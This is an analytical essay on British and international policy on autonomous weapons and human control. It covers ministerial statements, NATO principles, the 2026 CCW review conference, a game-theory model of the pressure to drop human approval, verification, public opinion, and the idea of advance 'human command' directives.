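The British standard leaves the most to the user's opinion. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the UK Government wrote that it has no "fully autonomous" weapons, which it defined as those that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. By this definition, a drone that picks its own targets is not fully autonomous as long as officials consider the human involvement appropriate. The 2022 paper also accepts limits set before launch as a form of control, so human involvement can end once those limits are set.

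In its 2022 response, *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, the campaign group Article 36 welcomed the UK government's admission that some systems would be unacceptable but complained that the policy lacked detail. Computer Weekly reported that Drone Wars UK, a research and campaign group, called the Ministry of Defence's claims "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

NATO's principles also require that users be able to take steps, such as switching a system off, when it behaves in unintended ways. This requirement is hard to meet with a drone that has no radio link, although a timer that ends the mission might satisfy it. The principles are political commitments, and no court enforces them. The 42-state statement is a negotiating demand and does not bind even the states that signed it.

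### What Al Carns said in Riga

Al Carns, the British armed forces minister, said in May 2026 that there must be a human in the loop, but that the military also needs "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required", since Britain's adversaries would not worry about keeping one there. He was speaking to a newspaper after a drone industry summit in Latvia, not announcing a policy to Parliament, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. He added that some British missiles can already fly forward, identify targets and strike them.

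Carns said this was consistent with government policy, and he was right. A month earlier, another defence minister, Luke Pollard, had ruled out autonomous capabilities that operate "without context appropriate human involvement" in a written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces*, 2026). Neither that answer nor the 2022 paper commits the government to having a person approve each attack. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that removing people from targeting decisions could put heavy pressure on the law about responsibility and civilian protection. But international law experts told the newspaper that no British commitment explicitly bans removing them.

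The Financial Times reported a growing debate inside NATO over whether Western militaries must relax such constraints to compete with adversaries. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) also reported that other NATO countries were discussing this. Neither account mentions a formal proposal before the alliance. NATO would hardly need one, since its principles already leave room for weapons that attack without a person approving each attack, so the pressure is on national rules and habits.

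The debate had sharpened after an accident on NATO territory on 7 May, when two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials said the Latvian military was also considering whether the drones, perhaps confused by jamming, had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves. If so, the strike shows that a weapon can hit the wrong target when nobody can correct it on its final approach.

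### What Britain has decided since

Britain has put money into autonomous weapons without publicly abandoning its standard. The Defence Investment Plan of 30 June 2026 sets aside more than £5 billion for drones and autonomy. MiGFlug's *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire* (2026) reports that, under the plan, at least some future weapons will make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike. MiGFlug is an aviation website with no special access to the ministry, so its report is weak evidence of what the plan commits Britain to, though it fits what Carns said a month earlier.

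The British army's ASGARD network uses AI to find targets and suggest weapons. The head of the army said that it completes in seconds or minutes work that once took hours or days. A human is in the loop for now, but officials have suggested that this could change, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*. If the system can technically run without human oversight, as Drone Wars UK also reports, a change of orders could be enough to remove the person.

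In February 2026, before Carns spoke, the government began a review of its regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems to make them "fit for the current era of threat". Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) notes that Andy Burnham then replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Wes Streeting became the third defence secretary of the summer.

In August, Burnham's government signed an agreement that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and in September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) argue that such rapid investment could undermine British security without mandatory testing and more openness about how the military uses AI.

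When an MP asked in October how Britain was working with others to regulate military AI, the Foreign Office listed a UN resolution, a series of international conferences and work with NATO. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), mentions neither a treaty nor a change to the British standard.

### The draft text in Geneva

UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its expert group has written a draft known as the rolling text, which has two tiers. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for example because their effects are uncontrollable. They would require context-appropriate human judgement and control over all other autonomous weapons, partly by limiting the types of target and the area, duration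 and scale of an attack.

The ban would change little by itself, because using such a weapon is already illegal. The limits matter more, because under them a commander could still send a drone after radars in a small, empty area but would find it hard to defend a six-hour hunt through a town.

The ICRC wants broader prohibitions, covering all autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict. A ban on targeting people would be easier to apply than a duty to exercise appropriate judgement, because it depends on the target profile and not on anyone's opinion of the context. It would also forbid some uses that pose little danger to civilians, such as an automatic gun inside a fenced and empty border post.

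The major powers want different things:

- The United States prefers voluntary norms to a treaty, in line with its own policy of requiring human judgment without approval of each attack.
- Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.
- China has said that it could support a binding agreement, but in a 2022 working paper it defined unacceptable weapons very narrowly. They would be lethal, free of human control throughout their use, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expect.
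- India has called a binding treaty premature. In 2023 it was one of four states, along with Russia, that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

If China requires all five features together, a ban based on its definition would cover almost no weapon that a military might want. Adding a stop command would be enough to make a weapon acceptable, so China could support such a ban and give up very little.

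### The review conference of November 2026

Delegations were still sharply divided when the expert group's first session of 2026 ended on 6 March, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The group's work was meant to prepare for the treaty's review conference in November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a legally binding agreement by 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year.

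The conference ended on 21 November after an all-night session. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The states will decide whether the instrument will be legally binding only once they have a draft.

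Accounts differ on who blocked formal negotiations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Bot Mutiny and Stanciuc, 2026) names Russia, while *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) names both Russia and the United States. Under the consensus rule, either state's objection would have been enough, so American support would not have produced a treaty while Russia objected.

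The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, though some of those open to negotiation might have rejected the final terms. The ICRC regretted the result, while the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called it a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

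Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. They would not need Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind either country. A British government worried about Russian weapons would gain no assurance from a treaty that Russia had not joined.

### The rivalry argument as a table

Carns expects rivals to show no restraint. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 similarly called the country's competitors "unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards", in a passage an MP quoted in Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems*. Whether this expectation justifies relaxing human control depends on what each side would gain and risk.

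Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to keep human approval of attacks or drop it. The numbers are invented. A state that drops approval gains 4 if its rival keeps it, because it can attack faster and with more weapons. The rival loses 8, since losing a war hurts more than winning one helps. A state that drops approval also loses 1 through accidents, such as strikes on its own side. If both drop it, neither has an advantage, and each loses a further 2 because their automated weapons may trigger each other. The table gives A's score, then B's.

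| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −8, 3 |
| A drops approval | 3, −8 | −3, −3 |

If B keeps approval, A scores 3 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. If B drops approval, A scores −3 by dropping it too and −8 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping approval whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both drop it and score −3, though both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

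A higher cost of accidents changes the choice.

| Cost of accidents to a state that drops approval | Score for dropping it if the rival keeps it (keeping scores 0) | Score for dropping it if the rival drops it (keeping scores −8) | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | −3 | Drop approval in either case |
| 5 | −1 | −7 | Do whatever the rival does |
| 7 | −3 | −9 | Keep approval in either case |

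A rival's behavior affects the decision only in the middle row. If accidents do little harm, a state gains by dropping human approval even against a rival that keeps it, so Carns would not need to mention adversaries. If they do great harm, a state should keep approval even against a ruthless opponent. To complete his argument, Carns would have to show that removing the person gives a large enough military advantage to outweigh the errors.

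The evidence for that advantage is strong for ship defences facing many missiles at once, but much weaker for attack drones, because terminal guidance already defeats a jammer near the target while a person still makes the choice. A government can therefore relax control for one type of weapon and keep it for another. This option is not visible in the table, where approval is a single decision.

Governments may also underestimate the harm from accidents when other people suffer it. The drones that struck Latvia damaged an ally of Ukraine, and civilians near a target have no say in either side's choice. Publishing incident reports would make that harm harder to ignore. Küsters and Conradie (2026) find in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that geopolitical pressure and political resistance to accountability undermine human oversight even where it formally exists. Their think tank, cep,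 proposes compulsory reporting of AI incidents and an EU or NATO standard that members could offer to other countries in negotiations.

### When verification and reciprocity help

Rivals usually face the choice more than once. Suppose accidents carry a penalty of 1, as in the first table, and each side keeps human approval until it catches the other dropping it, then drops it for good. A side that cheats gains 3 in every round until its rival finds out, then loses 3 in every round after that. With these scores, cheating brings no net gain on average if there is at least a 50% chance that the rivalry will still be going when the rival finds out.

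The speed of detection therefore matters. If detection takes one round, a 50% chance that the rivalry continues from each round to the next is enough to discourage cheating. If it takes two rounds, the chance must be about 71%, and if it takes ten, about 93%. Reciprocity works best in a long peace between states that can observe each other, and badly just before a war that one side expects to win quickly, because later punishment hardly matters to that side.

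It is hard to detect whether a weapon needs human approval to attack, because the requirement may be only a software setting. An inspector can count missile launchers from a satellite image, but two drones that look identical can differ only in whether their software waits for a person. Inspectors would need to see code and attack logs, which governments guard closely. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes fear of this kind of disclosure as an obstacle to any deal.

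Some violations would leave physical evidence, though, like the missing antennas and the stored target list that investigators found in Russian drones. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be easier to check than a duty of meaningful human control, because a target list containing "person" would be strong evidence against the user. But investigators would usually get that evidence only after an attack, and only if the weapon's computer survived.

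Carns wants Britain to be able to remove the human without always doing so, which makes this problem worse. If a weapon has a switch that removes the need for human approval, Britain can require approval in peacetime and still react quickly if an enemy stops requiring it. But an opponent who knows about the switch cannot tell how Britain has set it, and has a reason to build one too.

### Public opinion

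Voters may limit what governments can do. In a 2020 Ipsos poll across 28 countries, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% of adults opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. The poll predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so opinion may well have changed since.

Opposition also depends on what people hear about the weapons. In a 2016 study of Americans, Michael Horowitz found that people were more likely to support developing them if told that rivals were doing so, or that the weapons would protect American troops. This resembles the middle row of the accident table, where the right choice depends on the rival. A government that stresses foreign threats could therefore weaken the opposition it claims constrains it.

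In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark distinguishes people who think that only humans can make moral decisions from those who judge a weapon by its results. Better accuracy might persuade the second group, but it would not answer the objection that a machine should never decide to kill.

### From human control to human command

The Australian researcher Kate Devitt suggested a different standard in *Meaningful Human Command*, a 2023 work on responsibility for autonomous weapons. Because some attacks happen too fast, or missions last too long, for a person to follow them attentively, commanders would make their decisions beforehand in an "advance control directive". Devitt modelled this on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

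Such a directive for a drone that hunts radars might name the type of radar, the area and the hours, forbid any attack when people are nearby, and require the drone to return if its camera fails. The commander would sign it and be accountable for the result. This could involve much more thought than a quick approval during an attack, and investigators would have a record of what the commander intended.

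A treaty that used "command" instead of "control" would probably be easier for the United States and Britain to accept, since both already allow human judgment to end at launch. It would also drop the demand that someone be able to stop an attack, which many supporters of meaningful human control consider essential.

The medical comparison also has a weakness. Patients often fail to foresee the situation their directives will be applied to, and a doctor or relative then has to interpret them. A drone out of contact would have to interpret its directive alone. If the order forbids attacks near civilians and the camera shows four figures beside the radar, the drone would have to judge whether they are farmers or the radar's crew, however carefully the commander worded the order.
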